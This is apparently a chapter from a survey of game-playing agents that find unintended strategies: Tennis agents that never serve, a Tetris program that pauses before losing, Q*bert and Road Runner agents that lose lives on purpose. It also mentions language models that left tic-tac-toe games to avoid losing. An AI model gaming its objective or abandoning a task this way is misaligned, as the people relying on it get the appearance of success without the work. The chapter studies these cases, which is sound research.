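Firoiu and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the state in which each action would take effect. They tested it in Melee, with agents that read positions and other data directly from the game instead of images. Prediction made the agent slightly worse against the game's scripted opponent but much better against other trained agents. The agents also played Professor Pro, then the UK's top player. With a delay of 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, an agent without prediction lost all six games. An agent with prediction won three and lost five, although it had trained for less than half as long.

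Differences in delay complicate comparisons between agents. In *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026), a Melee agent with no added delay won 240 of 244 games against agents with delays of 21 or 24 frames. The researchers did not measure how much of this lead came from the difference in delay. Faster reactions can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also won all 68 games against a rival without delay. Their agent also reads the game's data instead of images.

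### Playing while the game keeps running

In most experiments, the emulator waits while the agent computes its next action. If the game keeps running, the computation causes a delay. Anokhin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks in which each layer takes one game step to compute, so a five-layer network acts on a screen that is five steps old. They added shortcuts that let newer information skip some layers. This helped, but on MinAtar, a set of small games inspired by Atari, agents with the best type of shortcut scored only about 52 per cent as much as an agent without delay.

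An agent that does worse in real time may be acting too late or choosing worse actions. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in a shooting task based on Doom. Their agent read short text descriptions of the scene and had learned by imitating a scripted teacher. In one condition, the teacher had to wait for the agent's server before each decision, so it made its usual choices with the agent's delay.

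On a Windows computer, this wait lowered the teacher's shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points across three studies. Replacing the delayed teacher with the agent lowered accuracy by another 6.3 to 8.6 points. On a Linux computer that skipped almost no game steps, the wait did not lower accuracy, but the agent's worse choices still lowered it by 5.6 points. Machado and colleagues had objected to using real-time play as a source of randomness because results would be hard to reproduce on different hardware, and the difference between these two computers supports that concern.

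Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, has studied real-time play on Atari. According to Carmack's notes, older learning algorithms mostly get worse gradually as he adds delay, though they decline faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer algorithms fail because they predict the game using models in which an action takes effect immediately. He gives no scores for this comparison.

The company has also built a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick, described in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026). A camera films a small screen, a computer chooses an action, and three motors move the joystick and press its button. Coded markers beside the picture show the rewards. The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten game frames, to respond, not counting the neural network's computing time. Besides the camera image, the network receives a running average of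 its recent actions, which gives it some information about movements not yet visible on the screen.

The agent learned to play all six games in the experiment, including Pong and Seaquest, in runs of five and a half hours. Javed and colleagues did not train the same agent without the delay, so the experiment doesn't show how many points the agent lost because of the delay.

The researchers tested how closely the agents' timing depended on the robot they trained on. After six hours of training, they moved each agent to a second robot of identical design. Scores fell in all six games, and fell furthest in those that required precise timing. In Pong, the agent still moved its paddle towards the ball but kept missing it by a small margin. In two of the games, the researchers let agents continue learning on the second robot, and the agents' scores improved.

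## Tennis: avoiding defeat by never serving

In Atari Tennis, the agent plays one set against a game-controlled opponent, and the first to win six games with a lead of two wins the match. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. It loses a point if it swings too late, but it can avoid losing any points by never serving.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Arcade Learning Environment, explains on its documentation page *Tennis* that the player must press "fire" to serve at the start of each point. The game never forces a serve, so an agent that never presses the button keeps its score at 0 for as long as the emulator runs, much as a Tetris player can put off defeat by pausing.

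In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced software that can end an episode after a fixed number of frames, a feature "needed for a small number of games to ensure that they always terminate". Their example was a degenerate Tennis agent that plays forever by "refusing to serve". In their experiments, they stopped every episode after five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames.

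### When serving is worth it

Let p be the chance that the agent wins a point after serving. The expected reward for the point is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

and the reward for not serving is 0. Serving is therefore better only if the agent wins more than half its points. Random play scores about −24, which means losing six games in a row without winning a point. For a beginner, p is close to 0 and each serve costs about one point. An agent that has improved enough to win 40 per cent of its points still loses 0.2 per serve on average.

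If every point lasts n decisions and the agent keeps serving, its discounted return (ignoring the end of the match) is

$$V = (2p-1)\,\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}$$

The discount factor changes the size of V but not its sign, so the threshold stays at 50 per cent. With p = 0.4, n = 50 and γ = 0.99, V is −0.31. Waiting 50 decisions before the first serve improves this to −0.19, and waiting longer brings it closer to 0, so the agent does best by never serving.

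Discounting does move the threshold if wins take longer than losses. A weak player can lose a point by missing the first return, but may need a long rally to win one. If a lost point ends after l decisions and a won point after w, serving is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+\gamma^{\,w-l}}$$

If winning a point takes 50 decisions longer than losing one, an agent with γ = 0.99 has to win 62 per cent of its points for serving to be worthwhile. With γ = 0.999, the value Bellemare and colleagues used, the threshold is 51 per cent.

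### Why the agent gets stuck

An agent has to improve gradually from losing every point to winning most of them, and until it wins half its points, it scores less than an agent that stalls. Stalling is therefore a local optimum. A perfect learner would serve, because an agent can beat the built-in opponent.

An agent that stalls also gets less practice, and how much less depends on how often it acts at random. Nine of the 18 possible actions include "fire", and any of them serves. A DQN agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time serves by accident about once every 20 decisions, or 1.3 seconds, so it gets plenty of practice at returning the ball even if it never serves on purpose. If only 1 per cent of its actions are random, it takes 200 decisions on average to serve by accident. If points last 50 decisions, the agent then spends 80 per cent of its time stalling.

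Q-learning can use these accidental points to improve its estimates for the rally. Once the agent plays well enough, the estimated value of serving rises above 0 and the agent starts to serve deliberately. Policy-gradient agents find it harder to recover. If such an agent gives serving a probability of 0.001 per decision, it serves about once a minute. Even when serving has become the better choice, the average update towards serving is about 250 times smaller than at a probability of 0.5.

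### What the published scores show

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained an agent called Rainbow-IQN on 61 Atari games. It extends Rainbow by estimating the range of possible returns instead of only their average. The table combines its Tennis scores with those of Bellemare and colleagues and the score of Mnih and colleagues' human tester.

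| Player | Tennis score |
|---|---|
| Random play | −24.0 |
| Human tester | −8.3 |
| Learning agents of Bellemare and colleagues | −0.1 to −0.2 |
| Rainbow-IQN after 10 million frames | −3.19 |
| Rainbow-IQN after 50 million frames | −0.02 |
| Rainbow-IQN after 100 million frames | −0.07 |
| Rainbow-IQN after 200 million frames | −0.03 |
| One fixed action throughout | 0.0 |
| UCT search | 2.8 |

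UCT is a search method that tries button presses in a copy of the game before each move. It won more points than it lost, so the game can be won. Holding one fixed action scored best among the other methods that Bellemare and colleagues tested, and they attributed this to "refusing to play".

The learning agents' scores are hard to explain except by stalling. Each Rainbow-IQN score is an average over 100 episodes, so the last three correspond to net losses of 2, 7 and 3 points per 100 episodes. If the agent were exactly as good as its opponent and played 50 points per episode, its net score over 100 episodes would typically differ from zero by about 70 points by chance alone. Three totals this close to zero would then be very unlikely.

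Toromanoff and colleagues also describe this behaviour, writing that random exploration in Tennis and Pitfall! brings far more losses than gains, so the agent "effectively learns to do nothing", for example by not serving. They do not report how often Rainbow-IQN served, and their Tennis result comes from a single training run.

An agent could also score 0 by keeping the ball in play forever. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) reports that an agent in a purpose-built tennis simulation kept up defensive rallies until it ran out of steps. The scores alone can't rule this out for the Atari agents, but never serving is the more likely explanation because it takes no skill.

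On the human-normalised scale, a score of 0 in Tennis counts as about 153 per cent, because the human tester lost by 8.3 points. An agent can therefore beat the human score without hitting the ball.

Agents may not even learn to stall if the penalty for losing arrives too late. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) changed Tennis so that the only reward was the final score, given at the end of the game. Four standard agents, including PPO and Agent57, scored −23. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 23 points that arrives after 1,000 decisions has a discounted value of −0.001, so an agent has almost nothing to gain by stalling.

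The researchers then used language models to identify, from the game's manual, which objects a player should hit. The agent received a bonus of 5 for touching those objects and a penalty of 5 for touching the others. With these bonuses and penalties, the four agents scored between −6 and 0. Agent57 scored 0, which could mean an even match or a stall. The bonus probably rewarded contact with the ball, which would have given the agent an incentive to serve.

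### How time limits distort scores

Most researchers limit the length of an episode, which ends the stall. EnvPool, a current software library for running many games at once, stops Atari episodes by default after 27,000 decisions, about 30 minutes of play.

The time limit affects every game, including those in which agents don't stall. In Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. It scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that several strong agents had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they had all reached the limit. They also suspect that a published PPO score of 2,311,815 in Atlantis came from a longer game than the researchers intended, since it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

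Time limits also affect comparisons with the best human players, because people often needed several hours to set their records. When Toromanoff and colleagues scored the same Rainbow-IQN agents with different time limits, none beat the human world record within five minutes, one did within 30 minutes, and four did without a limit. Tennis was not part of this comparison because it had no registered world record.

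Their last objection is that the limit doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve, since agents still learn not to serve.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defends the 30-minute limit. It argues that a limit requires agents to reach high scores quickly, and that without one, agents in games such as Kangaroo would go round in circles forever.

### Stopping after five minutes without a reward

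Toromanoff and colleagues propose letting an episode run for up to 100 hours, but ending it if the agent receives no reward for five minutes. They propose the five-minute limit mainly because of a fault in the emulator. In BattleZone, and less often in Yar's Revenge, the game can get stuck in a state that no action can end. The researchers tried random actions for more than 20 hours of play without getting a reward or reaching the end of the game. One such hang can ruin a whole training run, because the agent gathers no useful experience afterward. They found these faults by chance and think that other games may have them too.

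The rule also limits the time an agent can waste by not starting a game. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games that stay frozen until the player presses a button or moves, among them Tennis, Breakout and Bowling. In six of them, the player has to do so again after losing a life. Toromanoff and colleagues observed that an agent can get stuck in these pauses for a long time and fill its replay memory with useless steps. The problem is worse if training doesn't treat a lost life as the end of an episode, since the agent then faces many of them without a reset. Using all 18 actions instead of only those the game needs may also make the right button harder to find.

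In Breakout, pressing "fire" launches the ball and can't lose the agent points, so an agent that doesn't press it at once hasn't learned what the button does. In Tennis, an agent may avoid the button because it has learned that pressing it serves the ball, which puts it at risk of losing points.

The Farama Foundation recommends pressing the starting button automatically after each reset, which EnvPool can do. This launches the first ball in Breakout. In Tennis, it serves only the first point, so an agent that loses that point can still stall by not serving the next one.

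The five-minute rule doesn't make serving more attractive. An agent that stalls receives 0 whether the episode ends after five minutes, after 30 minutes or never, while an agent that serves and loses receives a negative return. The rule saves computing time, but the agent faces the same choice in the next episode. The Rainbow-IQN agent in the table trained under this rule and still finished with a score near 0. Toromanoff and colleagues did not train a second agent without the rule, but the calculation gives no reason to expect a different result.

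A penalty at the end of the five minutes would not help much either. The agent makes 4,500 decisions in that time, and its four most recent images don't show how long it has been waiting, so its network has to give roughly the same value to every moment of the wait. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 point lowers that value by only about 0.02 on average. A penalty of 24 points, the most the agent can lose in a match, would lower it by 0.53. An agent that serves and loses a point every 50 decisions has a return of −1.53, so it would still do better to stall.

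The rule also does not stop an agent that collects a small reward every few minutes, because each reward resets the timer. Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents do this in five games, including Kangaroo, which the 2021 review used as an example to argue against unlimited episodes.

### Making the stall cost points

A penalty works better if it comes soon after the agent fails to act. In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) added support for multiplayer versions of 18 Atari games, most of them for two players. In four of the games (Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers), one player could hold up the game forever by doing nothing. They changed the rewards so that a player who stalls for several hundred frames loses the game.

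Black and colleagues trained agents by having copies of the same network play each other. In Tennis, the trained agent moved quickly to the best spot for receiving a simple serve and stayed there, which worked against an opponent that pressed buttons at random. They did not train an agent without the penalty for stalling, so the penalty's effect is unclear. Playing against a copy also reduces the expected loss from serving. Two equally good players each win about half their points, so the expected reward for serving is about 0 from the start, the same as for stalling without a penalty.

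In the current two-player version, according to the Farama Foundation, a player who does not serve within three seconds loses one point, and the timer starts again. At 15 decisions a second, that is one point every 45 decisions. With γ = 0.99, stalling forever is then worth

$$-\frac{\gamma^{45}}{1-\gamma^{45}} \approx -1.75$$

This penalty is enough to make most agents serve, but not all. If points last only 30 decisions, an agent that loses every point gets a return of −2.84 from serving, so it still does better by stalling. At that length, serving becomes the better choice once the agent wins about 19 per cent of its points, compared with 50 per cent without the penalty. If points last longer than three seconds, even an agent that always loses does better by serving.

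In ordinary Tennis, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the two rewards add up to zero. The penalty changes this, because a player who fails to serve in time loses a point while the opponent gains nothing. Some methods for training competing agents assume that rewards always add up to zero, and this version breaks that assumption.

If the agent never had to serve, it could not stall by refusing to, and no penalty would be needed. To test trained agents, Blüml and colleagues made some versions of Tennis in which the player at the top of the court always serves, and others that keep the agent at the bottom. Combining the two changes would make the opponent serve every time, but the researchers did not try this as a cure for stalling.

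None of these measures prevents endless rallies. In the tennis simulation where this happened, the remedy was a penalty for unfinished matches and a small penalty for every step. The trained agent won between 62 and 69 per cent of the points on its own serve. A per-step penalty has to be small because it also discourages long rallies. At 0.01 per step, the total penalty for a 100-step rally cancels the reward for winning the point.

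## Tetris: pausing the game before it is lost

In 2013, a program playing Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost, and never resumed it. The program read the console's memory rather than learning from screen images, and nobody trained it by reward. It inferred from a short recording of a person's play which numbers in memory should go up. It then searched ahead in an emulator for button presses that raised them.

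*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, by the programmer Tom Murphy (2013), describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a home console of the 1980s. One part, learnfun, works out what counts as winning, and the other, playfun, chooses the button presses. The paper appeared on 1 April at a humorous conference, but the program is real, and Murphy reports in *Learnfun and Playfun*, the summary of a later talk, that it works on dozens of games without modification.

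### Learnfun: finding numbers that rise

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games usually store the number of lives, the player's position and similar values at fixed places in this memory. Learnfun replays the person's button presses in an emulator and records the whole memory at every frame, starting from the first press. Its design is based on the assumption that winning makes numbers in memory go up.

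A single number doesn't always show progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 comes after World 1-4, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 although the player has advanced. Learnfun therefore looks for ordered lists of bytes and compares them in dictionary order. It compares the first bytes, and looks at the second only if the first are equal, so 2-1 ranks higher than 1-4.

The table shows an invented example with three bytes at four successive moments.

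| Moment | World | Level | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 60 |

Learnfun starts with an empty list, which makes every moment tied with the next. It can add a byte to the list if the byte's value never falls between tied neighbours and rises at least once. "World" qualifies at first, but "level" does not because it falls between moments 2 and 3. Once "world" is on the list, those moments are no longer tied, so Learnfun ignores the fall between them and can add "level". The countdown never qualifies because it falls every time. When several bytes qualify, the program picks one at random, and it stops when no more qualify.

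One list is rarely enough, since even good play sometimes requires Mario to walk backwards. Learnfun builds 50 lists from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart. It then weights each list by how far its value rises between the start and the end of the recording, and gives a list no weight if its value falls.

The procedure doesn't identify what a byte means. A score qualifies, but a counter that increases every frame, or the byte that marks the current position in the music, may qualify too. The method also can't reward keeping a number low, which is a handicap in Tetris, where the player has to keep the pile of blocks short.

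Learnfun also cuts the person's button presses into ten-frame chunks, each a sixth of a second long, and counts how often each chunk occurs. The search builds its input sequences from these chunks.

### Playfun: testing moves against 40 futures

Playfun keeps 40 "futures", which are sequences of presses it might make next. Each is between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds. They start out as random chunks of the person's play, with common chunks more likely. The program then repeats the following steps:

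1. It takes the first ten frames of every future as candidates for the next move, and adds random chunks if there are fewer than 40 different ones.
2. For each candidate, it loads the current state of the game, plays the ten frames, and then plays each of the 40 futures from there.
3. It compares the memory at the end of each run with the memory at the start, using learnfun's weighted lists. A candidate's score comes from the futures that raised the lists.
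4. It plays the candidate with the highest score.
5. It drops the five worst futures, replaces another seven with altered copies of the best one, and extends the rest with random chunks.

Each sixth of a second of play can therefore require 1,600 trial runs. On Murphy's computer, 16 seconds of play took about an hour. Like the Brute, playfun depends on the game having no randomness.

The futures let the program avoid dangers that the next ten frames don't reveal. A jump too short to clear a pit looks fine until Mario falls in, but all the futures that follow it end badly. The program can't evaluate anything beyond its longest future, though, so it misses mistakes that lose the game a minute later.

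During development, waiting often looked like progress because counters rise while the player does nothing. Sometimes every future came to consist of pressing no buttons. To prevent this, Murphy capped the weight of each chunk and kept some futures completely random.

### What happened in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall into a well. The player moves and rotates them to complete horizontal lines, which disappear, and the game ends when the pile leaves no room for the next piece. Murphy used Nintendo's version, which has several screens of menus. He pressed Start to get through them while recording, so Start, which also pauses the game, was among the chunks. The program first spent several seconds going back and forth between the menu and the title screen.

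Once the game began, the program stacked the pieces worse than random placement would, in Murphy's judgement. He suspected that the scoring was the cause, because placing a piece earns a few points at once. Clearing a line would have earned more, but it takes several well-placed pieces, and the search favoured immediate points. The placement improved a little when the pile was nearly at the top, probably because some of the futures the search examined now reached the end of the game. The program never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start and left the game paused.

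Murphy does not explicitly say why the program kept the game paused, but the search procedure suggests an answer. Suppose a list begins with the score, followed by a frame counter. During a pause the score stays the same, so if the counter keeps running, the list rises slightly. If the game ends and the score resets, the list falls. The program chooses a pause if it ranks higher than the futures in which the game continues, and by then those all seem to have ended in a loss.

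### Why the program resumed in Bubble Bobble

Playfun also paused Bubble Bobble, a game in which a small dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. On its last life, with monsters close by, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. It then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

According to Murphy, a paused screen probably looked like modest progress because numbers such as the music position kept rising. The pause also gave the search more time. While the monsters stood still, every ten frames the program used up the start of each future, discarded the worst futures and added new button presses. A thousand frames allowed about a hundred rounds. Eventually one future combined a press of Start with a sequence that worked, and the program followed it.

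The same process presumably ran while Tetris was paused. But new futures help only if some sequence of button presses can still save the game, and with the pile at the top, there may have been no such sequence.

Murphy disliked the idea of banning the Start button. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it could look for better futures without pausing, but he did not test this in the paper.

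### The same game with a better objective

A later search program shows how much of the bad play came from the inferred objective. Grieser (2026), in *My quest to see all of Tetris*, describes a program from the software-testing company Antithesis that plays the same Nintendo version. It also tries button presses in an emulator and returns to saved states, but people wrote its objective by hand:

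$$\begin{aligned}\text{score} = &-(\text{level}+50)\times\text{holes}^2 + 10\times\text{depth} + 30\times\text{lines}\\ &+ 50\times\text{readiness} + \text{game score}\end{aligned}$$

"Holes" are trapped empty squares, "depth" adds up how far down the well each piece landed, and "readiness" rewards a pile prepared for clearing four lines at once. At level 0, one hole subtracts 50 points and two subtract 200. Dropping pieces carelessly therefore loses far more points than it gains, whereas playfun had no term for holes.

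This program played through level 255, after which the game's level counter returns to 0. It would have gained little from pausing, because it evaluated a position only when a new piece appeared, and no new pieces appear while the game is paused.

The program got stuck once, at level 160. Grieser had misread how the game stores the number of cleared lines, so when the count went from 1,599 to 1,600, the program read it as 1,000. Clearing that line appeared to lose almost 18,000 points, so the search never kept a state in which the line had been cleared. After Grieser corrected the mistake, the program continued to the end.

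### What the popular version gets wrong

The objective in Murphy's program consisted only of lists of numbers that had risen while a person played Tetris. It contained no reward for survival and no explicit penalty for losing. In a common retelling, someone told an AI to survive for as long as possible and it worked out that it should pause, but Murphy gave no such instruction.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a well-known list of AI systems that met an objective in unintended ways, says the program paused "to avoid losing". That is a fair description of the effect, but not of the program's stated goal. Cracked's *Tetris* goes further, presenting the pause as an AI giving up and saying it noticed that every game of Tetris must end in defeat. With random pieces, every game does end eventually, because some sequences of pieces end the game however well a player places them, as *The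 Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. But playfun looked at most 13 seconds ahead, and it was losing because it had stacked the pieces badly.

Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) cites the pause while proposing, half in jest, an AI that loses points for every second it is active and can put itself to sleep. Playfun had no such penalty. If anything, the counters rewarded it for every frame, and it had to keep searching during the pause.

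### What a trained agent would do with a pause button

An agent trained by reward might also pause, depending on the reward. Suppose it has a pause button, makes the usual 15 decisions a second, and uses a discount factor γ of 0.99.

In most Tetris research, the agent gets one point per cleared line. Pausing only delays the return from playing on, so the agent gains nothing by it. When the agent can't clear any more lines, its return is 0 whether it loses or pauses, so even a perfect learner has no reason to prefer either.

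A beginner may be close to that point all the time. *tetris dqn*, a write-up of a trained Tetris agent, estimates that hundreds of steps pass between cleared lines and notes that random play almost never clears one. If the agent clears a line every 300 decisions, V is about 0.05 just after a line, and pausing for one decision lowers it by only 0.0005. Errors in the network's estimates could easily keep such an agent paused, for the same reason they can keep a chicken waiting in Freeway.

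A reward of 1 for every decision survived changes the result, provided that paused time counts. If the agent would otherwise lose after T decisions, the two choices are worth

$$Q(\text{play on}) = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = 100 - 100\,\gamma^T, \qquad Q(\text{pause for good}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 100$$

Pausing always earns more than playing on, but the difference is only 0.01 a minute before the loss, compared with 64 three seconds before it. An agent with this reward might therefore play until the last few seconds and then pause, as in the popular story. It could also pause on the first frame and never play, because that earns the same maximum of 100. If the reward stops during a pause, the incentive to pause disappears.

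The formula also shows that rewarding survival is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for losing, plus a constant. An agent that is only penalized for losing therefore has the same incentive to pause, much like the Tennis agents that refused to serve.

A perfect learner that gets a point per line and a penalty for losing would clear lines while the risk was worth it, then pause for good. Suppose the next few pieces will either clear a line, after which the agent can still pause safely, or end the game with a penalty of c. If we ignore discounting and any lines it might clear later, the agent should play on only if its chance of clearing the line is above c/(1 + c), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 91 per cent for a penalty of 10.

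There appears to be no documented case of a Tetris agent trained by reward that learned to pause. The *tetris dqn* agent received points for clearing lines and penalties for losing, but its write-up doesn't mention pausing. An agent can't learn to pause if pausing is not among its actions. In *GameWorld* (2026), a set of games for testing general-purpose models, the Tetris actions include a brief wait but no pause. *VideoGameBench* (2025) ends a run when the screen has stayed exactly the same for more than 100 steps, which would cut off an endless pause.

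The closest case in a trained agent comes from the board game Go. *Specification Gaming Examples* reports that a reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it.

A closer match to the popular story comes from language models, which did receive an instruction. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models played tic-tac-toe against a program designed to play perfectly. When the prompt told them not to lose, they often left the game rather than make a move that might lose. They didn't need to leave, since a careful player can always force a draw.

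## Q*bert and Road Runner: losing a life on purpose

The Tennis agents and Murphy's Tetris program avoided losing by stalling the game. In Q\*bert and Road Runner, agents lost lives on purpose because dying at the right moment earned more points than staying alive.

Each cube of the Q\*bert pyramid changes colour when the player lands on it, and the level ends when every cube has the right colour. A snake called Coily chases the player. In the 2018 study whose Seaquest agents ran out of air, Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found two unusual ways of scoring in the Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert. In one, the agent sacrifices lives to kill Coily, and the other depends on a bug.

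### Choosing networks by whole games

Their basic evolution strategy starts with one network of about 1.7 million weights. In each round, the program makes 798 copies, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and lets each copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and averages the changes of the best 50 into the next network:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}(\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}$$

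Here ε<sub>i</sub> is the random change in the copy ranked i-th, and σ sets the size of the changes. The best copy has a weight of 8.2 per cent in the average, and the fiftieth has a weight of 0.02 per cent.

Three choices made the unusual play possible. First, as in Seaquest, the method doesn't discount future rewards. Second, it doesn't clip rewards. According to Arcade History, a catalogue of old games, luring Coily off the pyramid earns 500 points and changing a cube earns 25, so one lure is worth 20 cubes. With clipping, the two would be worth the same. Third, the game continues after a lost life, up to a limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose this so that the agent could learn strategies spanning several lives.

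The unclipped rewards affected other games too. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where new enemies appear, but it did not react when the invincibility ran out.

### Luring Coily over the edge

The game's makers meant players to lure Coily off the pyramid with the flying disks beside it. The player jumps onto a disk just before Coily arrives, and Coily follows and falls. The agent instead collected some points, stopped completing the level, waited until Coily was next to it and jumped off the pyramid without a disk. Coily jumped after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent lost a life, but killing Coily earned it enough points to gain another, and it kept repeating the cycle.

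Human players knew a version of this trick but explain it differently. In an AtariAge forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), a player called FujiSkunk describes jumping off the top cube just as Coily jumps onto it. Coily follows, and the game doesn't deduct a life. If that is right, the agent didn't need to earn back a lost life, which makes an endless cycle easier to understand. Otherwise, the game would have to award an extra life about every 500 points.

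In both versions, a well-timed jump costs no life overall and a badly timed one costs a life for nothing. If the agent jumps too early, Coily is too far away to follow it over the edge. If it waits too long, Coily catches it. Let q be the chance that a jump works. An agent with N lives can then expect

$$\frac{Nq}{1-q}$$

successful lures before its lives run out. With four lives and q = 0.5, that is four lures, or 2,000 points. With q = 0.9 it is 36 lures and 18,000 points, and with q = 0.99 it is 396 lures and 198,000 points, if the time limit allows. Going from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy therefore multiplies the score by 11.

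The cycle may still have been a local optimum, because the agent gave up the 3,100-point bonus for completing a level, which is worth as much as six lures. A perfect learner might have earned points from both the lures and the bonus.

### The blinking pyramid

In the second solution, the agent completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to level two, the game made the cubes blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. The network did this in 8 of its 30 test games and got a low score in the other 22.

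Chrabaszcz and colleagues give the average as 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. These figures fit the description well. Suppose the eight successful games all ended with the same score M, and the other 22 with the same score L. The standard deviation then gives

$$M - L = \frac{433{,}050}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{30}\times\tfrac{22}{30}}} \approx 979{,}000$$

and the average gives an L of about 2,100 and an M of about 981,000. No single game would have ended anywhere near the average.

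The bug appeared in only one of the basic method's three training runs. The other two ended with average scores of 16,673 and 5,137, and the best run of OpenAI's version reached 12,775.

The selection method helps explain why such an unreliable network survived. Each copy plays only one game per round, so a copy that triggers the bug once by luck counts as much as one that would trigger it every time. If the copies triggered the bug as often as the final network did, about 213 of the 798 would do so in each round, more than enough to fill the 50 places.

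### What caused the bug

In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said the play didn't look right, though he was not familiar with this version's code. Some players on AtariAge suspected a fault in the emulator. But a player called gsampson35 said he reproduced the bug on his own console by copying the agent's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. Another player, FujiSkunk, remembered triggering it by accident years earlier, always with Coily on the pyramid at the end of the level.

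In July 2020 the user ChildOfCv proposed an explanation in another AtariAge thread, begun by LS650 (2018). Coily chooses its next cube halfway through its animation cycle and moves there at the end. If the level ends after Coily has chosen, the game resets the cycle, and Coily can choose again and move two cubes at once. In the agent's game, Q\*bert stood on the bottom row and Coily just above it. A double move would put Coily in a nonexistent seventh row.

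The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a list, with one entry per row. The countdown for the end-of-level bonus comes directly after this list. With Coily in row seven, the game would keep writing Coily's position over the countdown, so the countdown would never reach zero and the level would never end.

ChildOfCv called this a theory and had not yet checked it by watching the console's memory, but it fits FujiSkunk's recollection. It could also explain the 22 failures, because the level would have to end at a particular point in Coily's movement, with Coily in the right place. Each test game began with up to 30 random idle steps, which could easily shift the agent's moves relative to Coily's.

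### Road Runner: replaying level one

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs along a desert road, chased by a coyote. According to Gym's *Road Runner*, the player has three lives and scores partly by eating seeds. The player can lose a life to the coyote, trucks, land mines, cliffs or falling rocks.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through a "score exploit" that differs greatly from human play, but it doesn't describe the exploit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) defines a score exploit as maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It lists Road Runner among eight games where simple random exploration finds one, but gives no details either.

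In the usual account, the agent dies near the end of level one. The game then puts it back at an earlier spot on the road, where it can collect the same points again. The agent already plays this stretch well but would soon die in level two.

Let A be the number of points the agent earns by replaying the stretch, and B the number it earns per life in level two. An agent that reaches the end of level one with n lives can go on and earn nB. Or it can spend all but its last life on replays and earn

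$$(n-1)A + B$$

which is more whenever A is greater than B. For example, if A is 5,000, B is 1,000 and the agent has all three lives, going on earns 3,000 points and replaying first earns 11,000. The agent has to die late enough to have collected most of the points, but before it crosses into level two. If it gets better at level two, B rises and the exploit stops paying.

Discounting strengthens the incentive to use the exploit, because losing a life that the agent would have needed minutes later barely lowers its discounted return. Suppose rewards are clipped, so each seed counts as 1, γ is 0.99, and the agent eats a seed every ten decisions in level one but only every 30 in level two. Continuing in level one would have a discounted return of 9.5. If a new life starts after 45 decisions, dying is worth 0.99<sup>45</sup> × 9.5 = 6.0, while going on to level two is worth 2.8.

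The published scores don't show how often agents lose a life on purpose. *Observe and Look Further* (2018), which followed the training procedure of Hester and colleagues, reports that they ended episodes only when the game was over. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) gives Road Runner scores for three versions of DQN that treated each lost life as the end of an episode, which removes the reward for replaying.

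| Player | Lost life ended the training episode | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human game recorded by Hester and colleagues | – | 20,200 |
| Improved DQN of Hester and colleagues | no | 51,688 |
| DQN | yes | 38,042 |
| DQN with advantage learning | yes | 52,351 |
| DQN with persistent advantage learning | yes | 37,856 |

Advantage learning widens the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the others. The agent that used it had no incentive to die and still scored more than twice the best human score, so a score of 50,000 is not evidence of the exploit. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists much higher scores for later agents, with 168,665 for Agent57 and 447,833 for its successor, MEME. Researchers would have to record where such agents lose their lives to find out whether they use the exploit.

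### Ending the episode at each lost life

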